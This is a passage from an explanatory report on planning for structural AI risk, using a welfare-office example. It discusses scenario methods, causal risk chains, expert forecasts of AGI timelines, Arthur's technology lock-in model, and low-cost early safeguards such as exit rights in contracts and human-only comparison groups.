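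Planners can look for such knock-on effects with a Futures Wheel, in which a group writes a change in the centre of a page and adds rings of consequences around it. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) found that teams starting from risks suggested by a network of simulated AI agents identified more second- and third-order consequences than teams starting from risks written by practitioners. A longer list is not necessarily more accurate, so someone who knows welfare offices should then remove the implausible entries.

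The planners then mark branching points, after which two scenarios diverge and it becomes hard to go back. Examples are the renewal of a software contract, a court ruling on whether claimants have a right to a human decision, and the closure of the last training course for caseworkers. Planners know the dates of some of these events years ahead and can prepare for them.

They also need early signs of which scenario is unfolding. A useful sign is much more likely in some scenarios than in others. Rising use of AI would appear in all four scenarios, so it would not help. Suppose the planners consider fast and slow handover equally likely, and expect offices to halve caseworker training by 2029 in 80% of fast cases but only 20% of slow ones. If the cut happens, the chance of a fast handover rises from 50% to 80%.

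Regular forecasts of such signs have become much cheaper. According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, and hiring a team of top human forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

Finally, the planners test each intervention in every scenario. The entries below are illustrative judgements.

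| Intervention | Slow handover, organised resistance | Slow handover, little resistance | Fast handover, organised resistance | Fast handover, little resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A caseworker must decide every refusal | Works, but unions might have won it anyway | Works if inspectors check | Works while the public defends it | Becomes a formality |
| AI delegates help claimants to appeal | Add a little to what unions do | Help noticeably | Help if the office can handle more appeals | Help little if nobody has to answer |
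| The office can take its records and decision rules to another supplier | Rarely needed | Gives the office bargaining power | Lets the office act quickly on a court ruling | Leaves a later government a way out |

The contract right is the only one of the three that keeps some value when handover is fast and resistance is weak, though it is not impressive in any scenario. Planners who considered only the most likely future might have overlooked it.

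### Stories, causal chains and expert forecasts

Researchers have studied the future of AI with narrative scenarios, models of causal pathways and surveys of experts.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI. They could build the means to halt its development, run a single American national project, leave development mostly to companies, or slow each other down by threatening sabotage. For each scenario, MIRI asks what would make it viable, what its main difficulties are, how the world could move to another scenario, and what a successful end would look like. The question about moving between scenarios is especially useful for studying slow change, because it leads researchers to look for branching points.

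MIRI then rates each story for four dangers: loss of control to AI, misuse, war, and lock-in of a harmful regime. The story closest to today's situation, with light regulation of companies, scores high on loss of control and misuse, and medium on war and lock-in. These ratings are MIRI's own judgements, and they don't separately cover the danger of people slowly losing influence to AI systems that do what their owners ask.

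A scenario with dates is easier to check. AI 2027, published in 2025, describes a rapid takeoff in AI capabilities. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that events have moved at 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027. But details make a scenario less probable as well as more vivid. If ten independent details each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%.

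A causal pathway model divides a harm into steps so that people can look for a way to interrupt each one. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Once a system is available, society can avoid the harmful use, defend against the initial harm, or remedy the impact. One of the paper's three examples is a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. In a welfare office, a government could avoid harm by requiring approval before any automation, defend claimants by checking refusals, and remedy mistakes with back payments. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) likewise maps a path from hazard to consequence for six risks, including gradual loss of control.

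If researchers can estimate the probability of each step, they can multiply along the chain. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes event trees, which branch forward from an initial event, and fault trees, which work back from a failure to its causes. Suppose an office's AI wrongly refuses 5% of claims, staff miss 40% of those mistakes, and 90% of the people affected never win an appeal:

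0.05 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 1.8% of claims wrongly refused for good

Halving any one of the three numbers halves the result, but over ten years the numbers influence each other. If claimants stop appealing, the office hears about fewer mistakes and has less reason to check for them. Chin observes that people often call risks structural when they arise mainly from such feedback loops, and recommends studying these risks with methods that analyse the whole system. A simple chain is therefore more useful for assessing one office this year than a whole country by 2040, for which it is a poor guide.

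Expert elicitation means asking specialists for probabilities where data are lacking. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys experts repeatedly over three years. One of its questions is closely related to human influence. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that 58% of experts expected AI to make Americans better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of the public.

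An average of such answers can hide both disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that each accounted for about half the variation in experts' forecasts. Wording matters too. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader found that the first LEAP report had mishandled a question asking people to predict the panel's later judgement, and the institute corrected the error.

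To test an intervention, planners need conditional forecasts, such as how a new law would change the number of wrongful refusals. Alexander lists these among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. The three methods therefore work best together. Planners can use stories to find the branches, chains to find places to act, and experts to estimate probabilities that nobody can yet measure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) similarly combines scenario building with expert estimates.

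### How early choices become hard to reverse

Branching points matter because of path dependence. Brian Arthur, the economist whose equation Hila adapted, showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) how small early events can decide which of two technologies prevails. In his model, people arrive one at a time, choose technology A or B, and keep it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

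Suppose people value their preferred technology by 10 units more than the other, and each adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value. For someone who prefers A,

advantage of B = 0.1 × B's lead in adopters − 10

A and B are worth the same to people who prefer A when B leads by 100 adopters. In general, this threshold is the strength of their preference divided by the gain per adopter, as *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains. Beyond it, even people who prefer A choose B, so B's lead can only grow, which is called lock-in. At a lead of 150, B is worth 5 units more to them than A, so winning one of them back takes an incentive worth 5 units.

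Paying only those people would not reverse B's lead, because the other half would still choose B and the lead would stay at about 150. To make A prevail, a government would also have to pay people who prefer B, at 25 units each. The table shows the cost of paying every newcomer just enough to choose A until A is locked in.

| B's lead when payments start | Payment to a person who prefers A | Payment to a person who prefers B | Total cost |
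|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 250 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 150 | 5 | 25 | about 1,600 |
| 300 | 20 | 40 | 5,000 |

Acting when one technology leads by 300 costs 20 times as much as acting when the two are level. Arthur (1983) concluded from an earlier version of the model, in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, that under these conditions "timing becomes all-important". He also warned that a government may not know which technology is better, and that exploring many paths is expensive.

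The model also suggests how long a choice stays open. If the two sides start level, one locks in after about 10,000 adopters on average. If each adopter adds 0.2 instead of 0.1, the threshold falls to 50 and the average to about 2,500. Because lock-in depends on the number of adoptions and not the date, faster adoption leaves fewer years to act.

Lock-in is not inevitable. If the gains from further adoption level off, both technologies can survive. Economists also dispute whether QWERTY, the keyboard layout in Arthur's best-known example, is inferior to its rivals. And a powerful enough actor can settle a standard by law. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains that a railway gains from using the same track gauge as the lines it connects to. Britain set a standard gauge for its railways with the Gauge Act of 1846.

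Among AI dependencies, the protocols that companies' AI agents use to deal with each other fit the theory best, because a firm gains by adopting what its partners use. The same is true if suppliers begin to prefer customers whose agents can order automatically. Tools and training courses built around one company's model fit only partly, since they improve with more users only up to a point.

Other dependencies work differently. An office that reaches several models through a standard interface can switch between them quickly, so it is hardly locked in. More users can push up the price of chips and electricity, which is the opposite of Arthur's effect. Staff lose skills through lack of practice, even if no other office uses AI. Competitive delegation need not follow Arthur's pattern either. If delegating pays more whatever rivals do, as in Hila's dilemma, a rule that binds every firm could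 change the outcome at any time, unless lobbying has made the rule impossible to pass.

### Acting before the effects are clear

Acting early is much easier, but it is also harder to justify. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes David Collingridge's 1980 argument that while a technology is still easy to control, too little is known about its harms to justify controlling it, and that once the harms are clear, control has become expensive and slow. This is partly for political reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points to the groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it. A government that wanted to reverse its automation of welfare would have to overcome opposition from suppliers and satisfied claimants, as well as the technical cost of switching.

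Collingridge's answer was to make mistakes easier to correct. Genus and Stirling list several of his methods, including keeping options open, choosing technology that tolerates errors, managing entrenchment, and preferring many small units to a few large ones. Ten regional welfare offices that use three suppliers can drop one, whereas a government with a single national system may have no replacement ready. Auditing three systems costs more than auditing one. A government can also track entrenchment by estimating, before each contract renewal, how long its offices would take to adapt to working without the AI.

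Donella Meadows, a systems scientist, offers a guide to where to act. In order of increasing effectiveness, Meadows (1999), in *Places to Intervene in a System*, lists numbers at the bottom, such as tax rates, and ways of thinking near the top. Several interventions against structural risk fit her categories:

- **Numbers (12th):** the rate of a tax on AI.
- **Buffers (11th):** spare caseworkers who could take over from the AI.
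- **Balancing feedback (8th):** appeals that correct wrong decisions.
- **Information flows (6th):** an index of human influence.
- **Rules (5th):** a minimum level of human participation.
- **Goals (3rd):** what a welfare office is told to achieve.

Meadows's ranking is weakly supported. Belshaw writes in *TB872*, a set of course notes, that the list grew out of one particular situation and that Meadows called it "tentative" and its order "slithery". Arthur's model also shows why a fixed order can mislead. A payment is a number, which puts it at the bottom of the list, but a modest payment can decide the outcome while the two technologies are level and achieves almost nothing after lock-in. The list is most useful for reminding planners of options they have overlooked.

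### How long the window may be

The June 2026 LEAP results give one estimate of how long governments have before AGI. The panel defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. Experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039.

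Those dates depend on the condition. Combining the experts' medians gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The dates are also forecasts of when other experts will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it arrives.

Todd's October 2026 review suggests that the panel may be underestimating the pace of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress most, and AI experts less so. Only company leaders had overestimated it, by a small margin. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, around 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated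 solution to one in September 2026.

Even the June forecasts quickly became outdated. The panel's median forecasts were that, by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks AI could complete 80% of the time would take an expert between 3 and 4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

Todd scored short-term forecasts, so his review does not refute a median of 2050, but it is a good reason to give earlier dates more weight. Forecasts have also shifted in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that forecasters mostly moved their dates later during 2025, but everyone in its data who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also moved the AI 2027 team's dates slightly earlier.

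For structural risk, the speed at which institutions change matters more than the date of AGI. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. But AI-assisted work spread faster than most forecasters predicted, reaching 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025 rather than 4%. Protocols and contracts could become entrenched long before AGI, while a ministry might still decide most cases by hand years after it.

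### What is worth doing early under either view

A simple calculation can show which actions depend on who is right about timing. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a safeguard will prove necessary. Adding it later would cost 10, and needing it after the window has closed would cause a loss of 50. If p is the chance that the window closes before anyone knows whether the safeguard is needed, then

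expected cost of waiting = 0.3 × (p × 50 + (1 − p) × 10)

Someone who expects slow change might set p at 0.1, which gives 4.2. Someone who expects fast change might set it at 0.6, which gives 10.2. Assuming the safeguard works, both should pay for it now if it costs less than 4.2, and neither should if it costs more than 10.2. They disagree only if the cost is between those two values. These figures are invented, but the example illustrates why low-cost, reversible actions are worth taking early even if the forecasts are badly wrong. The cost of acting now should include the cost of undoing a mistake.

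Several actions probably pass this test, and each has an actor who could take it:

- **Ministries can write exit rights into AI contracts.** The supplier would have to hand over records and decision rules in a form that another supplier can use. This is much easier to negotiate before signing than after staff depend on the system.
- **Offices can keep a random 5% of cases with people who work without AI.** In an office with 10,000 claims a month, that is 500 claims, or about seven caseworkers if each claim takes two hours. The office keeps a team that can train others, and gets a comparison group that it could not recreate later.
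- **Parliaments can put expiry dates on permission to decide without a person.** Supporters of automation would then have to win a new vote every few years, instead of leaving its critics to organise a repeal.
- **Regulators can require AI agents from different companies to work together.** They can do this without choosing a winning protocol, which avoids the risk Arthur described of backing the wrong technology.
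- **Parliaments can wait before letting AI systems own property.** Leaving the law as it is costs little, whereas taking property rights away later would mean fighting everyone who had come to depend on them.

Other actions depend more on timing. Requiring human decisions across a whole economy would be expensive and hard to enforce, so it makes sense now only for someone who expects the opportunity to act to disappear soon. Governments can reasonably run pilots before starting large income-support schemes, since mass job losses have not appeared, but they could prepare the payment system in advance.

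Researchers face the same choice about their own time. Someone who starts a five-year doctorate in 2027 will finish in 2032. That is early enough if most of the LEAP experts are right, but a researcher who finds Todd's evidence more convincing would do better to join an existing team and work on a contract or law due for a decision in the next two years.
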